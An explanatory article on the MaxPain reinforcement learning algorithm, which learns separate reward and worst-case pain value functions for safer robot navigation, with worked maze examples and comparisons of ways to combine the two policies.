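# The MaxPain algorithm: learning reward and punishment in parallel for safer robots

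## Reinforcement learning with one reward signal, and the case for a second

MaxPain is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which a robot or program uses to learn what to do by trial and error. Elfwing and Seymour (2017) presented it in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* at a conference on learning and robotics in Lisbon. An agent that uses MaxPain learns two sets of predictions in parallel. Its reward value function predicts the reward that can follow each action, and its pain value function predicts the worst punishment that can follow. The agent weighs both when it chooses an action. Most reinforcement learning uses one set of predictions, in which harm counts as negative reward.

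"Pain" here means the part of the reward signal that falls below zero. The algorithm does not depend on whether a robot feels anything. The word fits to some extent, since Seymour argues in *Pain* that the core function of pain in people is also motivational, directing behaviour away from harm.

### A robot in a maze

In a simple example, a small wheeled robot moves through a maze of squares. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here the square it stands on. (For a real robot, it might be a camera image plus laser range readings.) An *action* is a move the robot can make. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a single number set by a rule the designers wrote. Jiexin Wang and Eiji Uchibe, who have developed MaxPain further at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, gave a simulated robot +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for hitting a wall in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement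 Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024). This example uses those values and gives every other move a reward of 0.

The *discount factor*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. It is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward that comes t moves after the next move is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a goal worth 5 on the next move is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 if it is two moves further away.

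Suppose the robot stands at a junction. A narrow passage leads to the goal in three moves, but the robot scrapes the wall on the first two of them. A wide corridor takes six moves and scrapes nothing. The discounted totals are:

- passage: −0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.81 × 5 = 3.10
- corridor: 0.9^5 × 5 = 2.95

Each total is an *action value*, written Q(s, a). It is the discounted sum of rewards the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It can be deterministic, always picking the same action in a given state, or stochastic, picking each action with some probability.

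The robot starts out knowing none of these values. Q-learning, the standard way to find them, nudges one value after every move:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, ·))

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the value moves toward its target. The term with "max" is the value of the best action available in the new state. This kind of update is called a *max backup* because it uses that value to update the action that led there. Suppose α is 0.5 and all values start at zero. The first time the robot drives from the last square of the passage into the goal, that move's value rises to 2.5, and the second time to 3.75. On the third pass, the move before it has a target of −0.5 + 0.9 × 3.75, or about 2.88. The goal's value spreads backwards through the maze in this way, one square at a time, until the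 values of the two actions at the junction settle at 3.10 and 2.95.

Because of the max, the update uses the value of the best next action whether or not the robot takes it, so the robot can act partly at random and still learn the values for the best route. This is *off-policy* learning, in which the agent learns about one policy from experience gathered by another, called the behaviour policy. (SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, is on-policy because it uses the next action the agent actually takes.) Off-policy learning is important for MaxPain because the agent has to learn about the worst it could do while mostly trying to avoid doing it.

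A robot has to make some mistakes while learning, because if it always takes the action with the highest value so far, it may never try the corridor. A common compromise is *softmax* choice, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(ηQ). The parameter η sets how strongly the values affect the choice. At η = 0, the robot in the example picks each route with equal probability. At η = 1 it takes the passage 54% of the time, and at η = 10, 81%.

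### Where the collisions go

*An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the vast majority of control methods in Q-learning's family learn from one action-value function. Designers who want a robot to avoid walls therefore usually give collisions a negative reward and add it to the other rewards, as in the example.

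In the example the sum takes care of it by sending the robot into the wall twice on every run. Nothing has gone wrong with the learning, since 3.10 is larger than 2.95. But the stored number gives no sign that one route does damage and the other does none. With separate totals for reward and punishment, the passage would come to +4.05 and −0.95 and the corridor to +2.95 and 0, and a designer could then decide how much a faster arrival is worth in scraped paint. (MaxPain's pain value function is not quite this bookkeeping, because it assumes the worst next action at every step.)

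A designer could make the corridor the better route by raising the collision penalty, but the right penalty depends on the maze, which the robot was supposed to learn about for itself. Here, any penalty above about 0.58 per collision is enough. If the corridor took ten moves, the penalty would have to exceed 1.11, and if the goal reward were 50, both thresholds would be ten times higher.

Mahajan and colleagues also point out, in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, that under a single feedback signal "early losses can be overcome by later gains", and that this breaks down when damage and reward are not interchangeable. A robot that wrecks itself while exploring cannot collect those later gains. A designer can include a very large penalty for wreckage in the reward signal, or end the run when it happens, but an agent that learns only from experience discovers that penalty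 by incurring it. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a separate punishment system could, for example, set a limit on losses that the agent must not cross during early learning.

In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour propose that best-case predictions, which Q-learning makes by taking the max over next actions, do not always lead to the safest behaviour. A collision that the robot could still avoid on its next move does not change a best-case prediction, so a square beside a wall can be rated as highly as one in the open. Even a perfectly chosen penalty leaves this problem, which MaxPain addresses with worst-case predictions.

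Neither argument implies that the robot will be safe while it learns. Researchers in a separate field, safe reinforcement learning, commonly state safety as an explicit constraint and often prove guarantees about it. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) contrast that approach with their own, which leaves safety implicit in the negative rewards and learns from failures. A MaxPain robot has to hit some walls to train its pain value function.

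### The evidence from the brain

Neuroscience partly prompted the 2017 paper. Elfwing and Seymour cite "some evidence" that the brain has a separate system for punishment, but they caution that the separation might be a workaround. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so a brain may need a second channel to represent negative values, while a computer can represent them directly. Elfwing and Seymour therefore ask whether there is any *computational* reason to predict reward and punishment separately.

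Seymour had produced some of the evidence himself. In *Differential Encoding of Losses and Gains in the Human Striatum* (2007), Seymour, Daw and colleagues scanned people's brains while they learned which images predicted money. Each of 24 subjects completed 200 trials, in which they saw an abstract image and then won the sum that went with it (50 pence or £1), lost it, or got nothing (Society for Neuroscience, *Study Shows Response to Financial Loss Parallels Brain's Processing of Pain*, 2007). In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain with a well-known role in reward, areas toward the front were more active when subjects did better than expected or escaped an expected loss. Areas toward the back were more active when subjects lost money or received less than expected. Seymour and colleagues described this as relative selectivity, in line with a similar front-to-back gradient in rodents.

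A gradient within one structure does not amount to two separate systems. The task also involved only prediction, so it could not show how people trade gains against losses when they act. Seymour, Daw and colleagues (2012) later studied choice in *Serotonin Selectively Modulates Reward Value in Human Decision-Making*. They gave people options that could each deliver money and pain, at random and independently of one another, and lowered serotonin in the brain with a diet that depletes the amino acid tryptophan. They found that the depletion weakened the value of reward, both in the choices and in the brain signals, and so changed how people traded reward against punishment. This result seems more telling for MaxPain, because if a treatment can selectively devalue one of the two, the brain presumably keeps them separate at some stage before it compares them.

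In the third study that Wang and Uchibe cite, *Striatal structure and function predict individual biases in learning to avoid pain*, Eldar, Hauser and colleagues (2016) investigated why some people avoid harm to excess, as in obsessive-compulsive disorder. They found that people learn to avoid pain in two ways. Some refrain from actions that hurt them, while others favour actions that have helped to prevent pain, and the striatum responds differently in the two groups. The first habit looks like learning from punishment, but the second looks more like learning from reward, with relief as the reward, so pain avoidance does not fit neatly into a single channel.

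Other researchers read the brain data as evidence that the brain measures gains and losses on a single scale. Tom and colleagues, whose work Bownds (2007) summarised in *Neural Basis of Loss Aversion*, found that activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex tracked potential losses against gains, while activity in regions linked to negative emotion did not change. *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals* describes a test of a formula close to the roboticist's, which added half the possible gain to half the possible loss, with losses as negative numbers. The researchers found three brain areas whose activity followed this formula, including the ventral striatum and the amygdala.

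Some evidence from brain chemistry supports separate systems for reward and punishment. *Sense of agency and decision making*, a review, reports that only 3% to 14% of dopamine neurons in one midbrain area appear to respond to unpleasant stimuli. It also describes an experiment in which a drug that the body turns into dopamine made healthy adults seek more reward in gambles over gains but had no effect on gambles over losses. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* takes a middle position, proposing that the brain may first compute anticipated gains and losses in separate regions and then integrate them, perhaps in the striatum. That would reconcile much of the evidence and is close to MaxPain's own layout, though the review offers it as speculation. The dispute bears on where the idea for MaxPain came from much more than on whether it works, because a second value function could help a robot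 or fail to help it regardless of how many the brain has.

### Earlier designs, and the versions since

The idea of two channels is older than MaxPain. Wang and Uchibe trace it to Okada, Yamakawa and Omori, who in 2001 gave an agent separate evaluations of reward and punishment and used the prediction errors from both to guide its exploration and correct its preferences among actions. In 2013, Lowe and Ziemke proposed a model in which the errors from each channel update a higher-level structure of actions. *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013) recommends two learned models, one for future reward and one for future punishment, to make predictions more accurate. MaxPain added the worst-case update for the punishment channel.

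The first version, in 2017, kept its values in the classic form of Q-learning and SARSA. It reversed the sign of the pain values and added the two value functions before choosing an action. Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe introduced Deep MaxPain, a version with neural networks, in 2018 and published a fuller account with robot navigation experiments in 2021. Deep MaxPain derives a separate policy from each value function and mixes the policies instead of the values. In 2024, Wang and Uchibe introduced softDMP, which replaces the hard maximum and minimum in the updates with smoother, adjustable versions and sorts the robot's experience into separate stores for the two value functions.

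The latest version, klDMP, dates from June 2026. Earlier designs learn the two value functions largely independently and combine them only when the agent acts. In klDMP, Wang and Uchibe use each policy as a reference for the other during learning, so what the robot has learned about pain also affects what it learns about reward.

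## How the pain value function is learned

MaxPain begins by splitting the reward r from each move into two numbers:

- r+ = max(r, 0)
- r− = min(r, 0)

With the rewards from the earlier maze, reaching the goal gives r+ = 5 and r− = 0, and hitting a wall gives r+ = 0 and r− = −0.5. Any other move gives zero for both. Each number then trains its own value function:

Q+(s, a) ← (1 − α+) Q+(s, a) + α+ (r+ + γ+ max Q+(s′, ·))

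Q−(s, a) ← (1 − α−) Q−(s, a) + α− (r− + γ− min Q−(s′, ·))

The update for Q+ is ordinary Q-learning on the positive rewards. The update for Q− is the same in form, except that it uses the value of the worst action in the next state instead of the best, which is called the *min backup*. Both functions can learn from the same move, and each can have its own learning rate and discount factor. For example, Wang and Uchibe used a discount factor of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for pain in their tests with simulated robots, so that pain fades faster with distance than reward does.

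The split depends on where the designer puts zero. If the designer subtracts 10 from every reward in a task that never ends, ordinary Q-learning still ranks the actions the same way, because every action value falls by the same amount. In MaxPain, the same change could make every reward negative, which would leave the reward value function with nothing to learn and make every move painful. The split also applies to the sum of the rewards and penalties for each move. If the robot scrapes a wall on the move that takes it to the goal, r is 4.5, and the pain value function receives no pain signal.

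### The name, and two accounts of the original rule

The name MaxPain makes sense once pain is a positive quantity. Let p = −r− be the pain of a move and P = −Q− the pain the robot predicts. Since the smallest value of Q− is the largest value of P with its sign changed, the update becomes

P(s, a) ← (1 − α) P(s, a) + α (p + γ max P(s′, ·))

This is Q-learning for an agent that tries to maximise pain. Maximising pain is equivalent to minimising negative reward, and the choice between them is only a sign convention.

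The sign convention does cause some confusion, however. In their account of the 2017 algorithm, Wang and Uchibe write the pain term as −Q−. If Q− is at most zero, as in their own papers, subtracting it would make painful actions more attractive. The formula steers the robot away from pain only if Q− measures pain as a positive number. When pain values are at most zero, safer actions have higher values, so the sum Q+ + Q− already penalizes dangerous actions.

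Papers also differ on how the original rule picks the worst next action. In the later papers, the min runs over the pain values alone. *A Story of Two Streams* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a different rule for the 2017 version, which uses a common Q value to pick both the best next action for the reward update and the worst for the pain update.

The pain update could differ substantially depending on whether it takes the min over pain values alone or uses the pain value of the action with the lowest total value. Suppose the next state offers two actions. The first has a reward value of 4 and a pain value of −1, for a total of 3. The second has a reward value of 0 and a pain value of −0.5, for a total of −0.5. A min over the pain values carries back −1. If the update instead uses the action with the lowest total, it picks the second action and carries back only −0.5. Pain on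 the way to a large reward would then tend to drop out of the pain value function, which defeats much of the purpose of having one. Wang and Uchibe's experiments test the min over pain values alone.

### What a max backup learns about pain

MaxPain trains its pain value function on the worst next action, which may seem odd when the aim is to avoid pain. The obvious alternative is to split the reward and use a max backup for both halves. The pain value function would then predict how much pain the robot will suffer if it avoids pain as well as it can.

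The trouble is that the answer is usually zero. Take a robot on an open floor with walls around it. On every square it has at least one action that avoids a collision, if only by standing still, and the same is true of every square it can reach. The best pain value available in any state is therefore 0. Putting this into the update, the target for any action is

r− + γ × 0 = r−

If the penalty for a collision is −0.1, the move that hits the wall gets a value of −0.1 and every other move gets 0. The robot learns not to drive into a wall it is touching, but it learns nothing about approaching one, because a move that ends right beside a wall has the same value as a move that ends in the middle of the room.

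A larger penalty does not help. If the reward for a collision is −10, the colliding move has a value of −10 and every other move still has a value of 0.

A max backup carries pain backwards when the robot cannot escape it. If a ramp is so steep that the robot will slide to the bottom and hit a wall whatever it does, the top of the ramp gets a negative value, and so does any square from which every route leads onto the ramp. A max backup measures the pain that the robot can no longer avoid, while a min backup measures the pain that it could still bring on itself. From most squares in a maze, the robot can avoid all pain but could still bring a good deal on itself.

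### Worst-case values around a wall

The min backup produces very different values for the same room. Suppose a collision gives a punishment of −0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a robot that hits a wall stays on its square.

For a robot beside a wall, the worst plan is to hit the wall, hit it again on the next move, and continue forever. Call the value of this square V. The first collision costs −0.1, and afterwards the robot is on the same square with the same worst plan, so

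V = −0.1 + 0.9 V

which gives V = −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1. A robot one move further from the wall can do no worse than drive up to it and then start hitting it. The drive costs nothing, so the value is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Two moves away, it is 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81. In general, a square d moves from the wall-side squares has a value of −0.9^d.

The values of individual actions follow in the same way. For a single straight wall with open floor beyond, they are:

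| Robot's square | Move toward the wall | Stop | Move away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the wall | −1 (a collision) | −0.9 | −0.81 |
| One move away | −0.9 | −0.81 | −0.729 |
| Two moves away | −0.81 | −0.729 | −0.656 |

With a max backup, every entry in this table would be 0 except for the collision, which would be −0.1.

The value of −1 is ten times the penalty for one collision because the worst plan repeats the collision indefinitely. If a collision ended the run, the three squares would have values of −0.1, −0.09 and −0.081, a tenth of the size but shrinking with distance at the same rate. The discount factor γ affects the size of the values and how far they extend from the wall. With γ = 0.99, the wall-side square would have a value of −10 and the square two moves away about −9.8, so the values would barely change over that distance. With the −0.5 penalty from the robot tests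 and γ = 0.9, a wall-side square has a value of −5, the same size as the +5 for reaching the goal.

A robot that learns by trial and error builds up these values gradually. With a learning rate of 0.5 and all values starting at zero, the first collision lowers the value of that move to −0.05. Suppose the robot later drives up to the same wall and turns away in time. It receives no pain signal, but the worst action on the square it has reached now has a value of −0.05, so the approach gets a target of 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.045. The value of the approach therefore drops to −0.0225 without another collision. The value of driving into the wall gets close to the full −1 only if the robot keeps hitting it. Even if each update moved the value all the way to its target, it would take 22 collisions to get below −0.9.

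### The U-maze

In 2024, Wang and Uchibe computed both versions for a U-shaped maze on a 9-by-9 grid. The start was to the left of an inner wall and the goal to the right. The simulated robot could move in four directions or stop. A collision gave −0.1 and everything else, including reaching the goal, gave 0, so the experiment isolated punishment.

The pain value function was learned by *value iteration*, in which the program is given the layout of the maze and repeatedly updates the value of every action on every square until the values settle. This removes the need to gather painful experience.

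The max backup gave every square a value of 0. The min backup divided the maze into three zones, with values of −1 along the walls, −0.9 in relatively safe squares and −0.81 in the safest ones. These are the values from the derivation above. There is no fourth zone, which suggests that no square is more than two moves from a wall-side square.

Wang and Uchibe then read two policies from each set of values, one that always picks the action with the highest value and one that always picks the lowest:

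- **Max backup, highest value:** the robot avoids collisions, but has no preference among the moves that do not cause one.
- **Max backup, lowest value:** the robot hits a wall if it is beside one, and otherwise has no preference.
- **Min backup, highest value:** the robot moves away from walls, even when it is not about to hit one.
- **Min backup, lowest value:** the robot heads for a wall and keeps hitting it.

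Both backups can yield a policy that avoids pain and a policy that seeks it. Wang and Uchibe call the min-backup policies "long-sighted", whereas the max-backup policies react only one step before a collision.

They also tried ordinary trial-and-error learning in the same maze. The robot with the max backup wandered roughly at random throughout. The robot with the min backup collected fewer penalties and eventually stayed in two safe squares for a long time. This was a single run, so the learning curves are weak evidence. The value-iteration result is much stronger evidence because it involves no sampling, and anyone can check it by hand.

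In their 2026 paper on klDMP, Wang and Uchibe trained two agents separately in the U-maze. One learned reward values from a signal of +1 at the goal, using a max backup, and the other learned pain values from a signal of −0.1 for collisions, using a min backup. The reward values rose steadily toward the goal and led to shortcuts. The pain values were low around the obstacles, which produced more cautious routes.

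### Designs that split the reward but keep the max

The Hybrid Reward Architecture is a deep learning method that breaks a complicated reward into components and learns a value function for each. Wang and Uchibe describe MaxPain's learning mechanism as similar, except that MaxPain uses the min backup for punishment. If a designer used the Hybrid Reward Architecture in the U-maze and made collisions a separate component, that component would have a value of 0 in every square, and the split would add very little.

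Split Q-learning, which Lin and colleagues introduced as a model of human reward processing and its disorders, is closer to MaxPain. It also has one stream for positive rewards and one for negative rewards, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum of the two. Unlike in MaxPain, the agent receives r+ and r− as separate signals on each move, so a scrape on the way into the goal would still register as pain.

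But Split Q-learning uses a max backup in both streams. Lin and colleagues added weights to each stream and to the agent's past learning to imitate different patterns of behaviour. Their "Parkinson's" setting multiplies punishments by about 100, because unmedicated patients seem to learn better from negative outcomes than from positive ones. In a maze where collisions are always avoidable, this would make the robot a hundred times more averse to the colliding move but leave it indifferent to earlier moves.

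Lin and colleagues also used MaxPain as a baseline and found that it performed poorly in a version of Pac-Man. This result counts somewhat against MaxPain, since it comes from outside the group that developed the algorithm. Its implications for the min backup are less clear, because Lin and colleagues describe MaxPain as picking its worst next action with a common Q value, which the later versions do not do.

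### Reversing the policy

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent ends up following the policy it evaluates, so its values forecast what will happen.

The pain value function's min backup evaluates the *pain-seeking policy*, which picks the action with the lowest pain value in every state. An agent that followed this policy would drive to the nearest wall and keep hitting it. To use the values for safety, the agent has to favour the action with the highest pain value instead. This is the *pain-avoiding policy*, which Wang and Uchibe call the "flipped" policy.

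With softmax choice, changing the sign of the exponent turns the pain-seeking policy into the pain-avoiding one. The pain-seeking policy uses exp(ηQ−), where η is negative, and the pain-avoiding policy uses exp(−ηQ−). For example, suppose η is −10 and the only three actions in the square beside the wall are hitting the wall, with a value of −1, stopping, with a value of −0.9, and moving away, with a value of −0.81. The pain-seeking policy then hits the wall 66% of the time, stops 24% and moves away 10%. The pain-avoiding policy hits the wall 10% of the time, stops 26% and moves away 64%.

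Because of the reversal, the pain value of a move is the discounted pain that would follow if the agent made that move and then made the worst choice on every later one. Moving away from the wall therefore has a value of −0.81, even though a robot that moves away and stays careful suffers no pain. The value is best read as a measure of how much room the robot has for later mistakes. It can also mislead the agent into avoiding a good move because of mistakes it would never make.

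Seymour suggests a similar interpretation for the brain, in which values for relief can approximate the best case of future actions, or "what to do", and values for pain the worst case, or "what not to do". He suggests that learning them separately conserves information. In the maze, for example, a square on the shortest route to the goal may also be beside a wall. A single best-case value reflects the short route but not the wall, while the two values together show how good and how bad the outcome from that square could be.

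There is no general proof that the reversed policy is safe. The usual argument that acting on Q-values is optimal applies to the policy the agent has evaluated, and here the agent must not follow that policy. Wang and Uchibe acknowledged in 2024 that the earlier Deep MaxPain work had not explained why the reversal helps, and they used experiments to try to clarify it. The U-maze gives a convincing reason to prefer the reversed min-backup policy over the ordinary max-backup one, at least when the agent only has to avoid fixed walls.

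### Worst choices and bad luck

The worst case in the min backup covers only the agent's own choices. Chance enters as an average. If an action can lead to several next states, its pain value settles at

Q−(s, a) = E[r− + γ min Q−(s′, ·)]

where E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The min is inside the average, and applies to what the agent does after it sees where it has landed.

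Suppose the floor is slippery, and a move takes the robot to a square worth −0.81 with probability 0.9 and slides it to a wall-side square worth −1 with probability 0.1. Neither outcome causes immediate pain, so the pain value of the move is 0.9 × (0.9 × (−0.81) + 0.1 × (−1)), or about −0.75. A method that also assumed the worst about the floor would use only the wall-side square and get 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.

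Methods of the latter kind belong to robust reinforcement learning. The designer specifies a range of ways the world might respond to an action, and the agent looks for the policy that does best if the world responds in the most damaging way within that range. In MaxPain's pain value function, by contrast, the environment is neutral, and the worst case comes from the agent choosing the most painful actions.

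One type of robust method comes closer to MaxPain. It assumes that an adversary takes control in the next state with probability κ, so it backs up the mixture (1 − κ) max Q(s′, ·) + κ min Q(s′, ·). If κ is 1, this is the min backup. But the method applies the mixture to the whole reward, and the agent then acts on the resulting values without reversing them. MaxPain uses the min only for punishment and still uses only the max for reward.

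Because the pain value averages over chance outcomes, MaxPain gives no special protection against rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall with a penalty of −100 lowers the pain value of a move by 0.1, the same as a certain bump with a penalty of −0.1. A designer who considers the risk of the fall much worse than the certain bump has to give the fall a larger penalty.

### Between the worst and the average

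The min backup is extreme in another way, since it assumes that every later choice will be the worst available. SoftDMP's smoother replacement for the max and min is the *mellow* operator, which can take any position between them. For a state with n actions, it is

MM_η = (1/η) log( (1/n) Σ exp(ηQ(s, a)) )

where the sum runs over the actions. The formula takes the exponential of each action value (times η), averages the results, and then undoes the exponential with a logarithm. When η is large and positive, the highest value dominates the average, and the operator approaches the max. When η is large and negative, the lowest value dominates and it approaches the min. As η approaches 0 from either side it becomes the plain mean. For values of η in between, the names are *mellow-max* (above zero) and *mellow-min* (below zero).

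For example, take the same three actions beside the wall, with values of −1, −0.9 and −0.81:

| η | Result |
| --- | --- |
| −∞ (min) | −1 |
| −100 | −0.989 |
| −10 | −0.932 |
| 0 (mean) | −0.903 |
| 10 | −0.876 |
| 100 | −0.821 |
| +∞ (max) | −0.81 |

Whether η is large depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, an η of 10 would do what 100 does in the table. The result differs from the hard max or min by at most log(n)/|η|, where n is the number of actions. For a robot with five actions and an η of 10,000, the largest value Wang and Uchibe tried, the difference is less than 0.0002, so each update is almost the same as a hard one.

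The operator comes from adding a term to the agent's reward objective that penalizes it for departing from uniformly random choices. The penalty shrinks as η grows. For pain, the same penalty makes the pain-seeking policy more random. The mellow-min therefore evaluates a robot whose later choices are bad but somewhat erratic, and η sets how consistently bad they are. At η = 0 the later choices are purely random, which is arguably more realistic for a clumsy robot than driving into the wall forever.

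The mellow-max is a *non-expansion*, meaning that if two sets of action values differ by at most some amount, their mellow-maxes differ by no more than that amount. Together with a discount factor below 1, this guarantees that repeated updates settle on a single set of values. The mellow-min is also a non-expansion, because it is the mellow-max of pain expressed as a positive quantity, with the sign changed back.

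Wang and Uchibe tested the whole range of operators on a chain of 21 states, where the agent could move left, move right or stop. Only the two end states gave a reward, −0.1 each, and no state ended the run. They computed the values for 15 settings of η, from −∞ through 0 to +∞, using the reversed policy for the negative settings.

Negative settings of η spread the pain much further. Values rose from the ends toward the middle, and the slope became steeper as η approached −∞. Positive settings gave a narrower range of values, although the smaller settings produced some curvature near the ends. Wang and Uchibe conclude that a softened max can convey some information about danger, while a softened min lets the designer adjust how much of the punishment travels back.

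With a discount factor of 0.9, as in the U-maze, a hard min multiplies the pain value by 0.9 at each step away from an end of the chain, so the middle keeps more than a third of the value at the ends. A plain mean over three actions multiplies it by about 0.57 per step, which leaves well under 1% after ten steps. With a hard max, the pain value does not spread from the ends. A designer who finds the min backup too pessimistic can therefore soften it, but the pain values will then cover less of the maze.

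## How reward and pain are combined when the agent acts

After learning, the robot has two values for each action, one for reward and one for pain, and must use both to choose a single action. The 2017 version of MaxPain combines the values directly, while Deep MaxPain derives a policy from each set of values and mixes the policies. The two methods can make the same robot move in opposite directions.

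### Adding the values

In the abstract of *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour write that MaxPain "scales the two predictions in a multi-attribute RL policy". Wang and Uchibe later described the result as a composite value function. Neither description settles the exact scaling. The simplest formula that fits both is a weighted sum:

Q(s, a) = c+ Q+(s, a) + c− Q−(s, a)

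The designer chooses the positive numbers c+ and c−. The robot takes the action with the highest score, or samples one from a softmax over the scores.

Suppose driving forward has a reward value of 4 and a pain value of −3, while turning has a reward value of 3 and a pain value of −1. If the reward scale c+ and the pain scale c− are both 1, forward scores 1 and turning scores 2, so the robot turns. Driving forward brings 1 more unit of reward than turning but 2 more units of pain, so the robot prefers it only if c+ is more than twice c−. The ratio of the scales determines how much extra reward is needed to offset each extra unit of pain.

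Only the differences between actions matter here. If both actions had an extra −10 of pain, the robot would make the same choice.

The same problem comes up whenever an agent has several objectives. In *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, Tajmajer uses a separate deep Q-network (DQN) for each objective. A DQN is a neural network that learns action values by Q-learning. Tajmajer also adds "decision values", an extra quantity meant to improve how the networks are combined.

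In the 2017 version, the scales c+ and c− may also affect learning. Lin and colleagues say that its updates use a common Q value to pick the next action. If so, changing either scale also changes what the two value functions learn. In Deep MaxPain and softDMP, the combination of reward and pain affects learning only through the experience the robot gathers.

### Mixing the policies

Deep MaxPain first applies softmax to each value function separately. This gives a reward-seeking policy, π+, and a pain-avoiding policy, ¬π−. The behaviour policy is a weighted average of the two:

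π̄(a|s) = w π+(a|s) + (1 − w) ¬π−(a|s)

The mixing weight w is between 0 and 1. The formula is equivalent to drawing each move from the reward-seeking policy with probability w and from the pain-avoiding policy otherwise.

Deep MaxPain averages the two policies, whereas a softmax over summed values multiplies them. Since exp(x + y) = exp(x) × exp(y), that softmax multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (The scales c+ and c− take the place of η+ and −η− in the separate policies.)

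Suppose a robot can go forward or turn. The reward-seeking policy goes forward with probability 0.9 and turns with probability 0.1. The pain-avoiding policy goes forward with probability 0.05 and turns with probability 0.95. An equal mixture goes forward with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

The product is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for going forward and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for turning. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a probability of 0.045 / 0.14, or about 0.32, for going forward.

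The gap can be much wider than this. The table keeps the reward-seeking policy at 0.9 forward and varies the pain-avoiding policy:

| Pain-avoiding policy, forward | Equal mixture, forward | Product, forward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (no preference) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.009 |

In the first row, the pain value function rates the two moves equally. The product leaves the reward-seeking policy unchanged, but the mixture still picks half the moves at random. In the last row, the pain-avoiding policy almost never goes forward. The product almost never does either, but the mixture still goes forward 45% of the time. With a fixed weight, an action's probability can never fall below w times its probability under the reward-seeking policy, however painful the action is, which seems like a serious weakness for a robot near a staircase.

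The two methods also differ in how often they choose a compromise. Suppose there are three moves: a short cut along a wall, a slightly longer route with some clearance, and a retreat. The reward-seeking policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the pain-avoiding policy gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.6. An equal mixture takes the longer route 35% of the time and each of the other moves 32.5% of the time. The product takes the longer route 67% of the time, because each of the other moves has a low probability under one of the policies.

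The mixture does have an advantage when a designer wants to limit the influence of pain. If the pain values are far too large, perhaps because the network has learned them badly, they can dominate a sum, but in a mixture with a fixed w they can determine at most a fraction 1 − w of the moves.

The terminology in the papers can obscure all this. In a table from their 2026 paper, Wang and Uchibe list the interaction in Deep MaxPain and softDMP as "value mixing", although the formula averages probabilities. The label makes more sense for the versions in which the values determine w. (The product also returns in klDMP, which multiplies each policy by an exponential of the other value function during learning, although its behaviour policy is still a mixture.)

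### Fixed and temperature-controlled weights

The simplest choice is to keep w constant. But w applies to every move, so its effects compound. Suppose the robot has to go forward three times in a row to get through a narrow passage, with the probabilities from the first example on each square. The reward-seeking policy alone would get straight through with probability 0.9³, or 73%, while the equal mixture would do so with probability 0.475³, or 11%.

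A constant weight also works badly before the robot has found the goal. Until then, all the reward values are zero, so the reward-seeking policy is random. With w = 0.5 and five actions, a robot facing a wall would still drive into it at least 10% of the time, even if its pain values for walls were already accurate.

The weight w can instead depend on the state. Wang and Uchibe note that it can adapt online to the relative strengths of reward and pain. Ananth's *Integrating Neural Pathways for Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024) describes Deep MaxPain as using a fixed temperature, τw, to determine how important pain is at each step. A temperature works like 1/η in a softmax, so a lower one gives a sharper choice.

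Ananth does not give the formula, but a natural one is a softmax over the sizes of the two state values:

w = exp(V+/τ) / (exp(V+/τ) + exp(|V−|/τ))

V+ is the highest reward value available in the state and V− is the lowest pain value. If V+ is 4 and V− is −3, this formula gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of 0.52 at a temperature of 10, 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 0.1. A very high temperature weights the two policies almost equally, and a very low one gives nearly all the control to the policy whose value is larger in magnitude. As with η, what counts as high depends on the scale of the rewards.

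Even at a fixed temperature, a formula like this gives a weight that changes as the robot moves, because V+ and V− change. The rule that converts them into a weight stays fixed. Ananth objects to that rigidity and proposes a neural network that would take past context into account.

### Hard-max weighting

*Hard-max weighting* is the limit of this formula as the temperature approaches zero. The agent follows only the reward-seeking policy (w = 1) if V+ is larger than |V−|, and only the pain-avoiding policy (w = 0) if |V−| is larger. Wang and Uchibe used this rule for all the reward-punishment methods in their 2024 robot tests, and again for softDMP and klDMP in 2026.

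In the first few runs, before the robot finds the goal, the reward value V+ is zero everywhere, so any pain the robot has learned about in a state is enough to give control to the pain-avoiding policy. As the reward values grow, the reward-seeking policy takes control in more of the maze.

How much of the maze it can take over depends on the sizes of the reward and pain signals and their discount factors. The calculation below applies the settings of the 2024 robot tests (5 for the goal, −0.5 for a collision, and discount factors of 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for pain) to an idealised grid. It is an illustration, not one of Wang and Uchibe's results. It assumes that both value functions have finished learning and that a robot beside a wall can hit it on every move.

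The reward value is 5 on the last square before the goal, and it falls by 1% for each move further back. A robot k moves short of that square has

V+ = 5 × 0.99^k

The pain value beside a wall is −5, the total for hitting it forever, and it shrinks by 10% for each move away. The comparison then comes out as follows:

- **Beside a wall:** the reward value would have to exceed 5, which it never does. At best the two are equal, on the last square before the goal.
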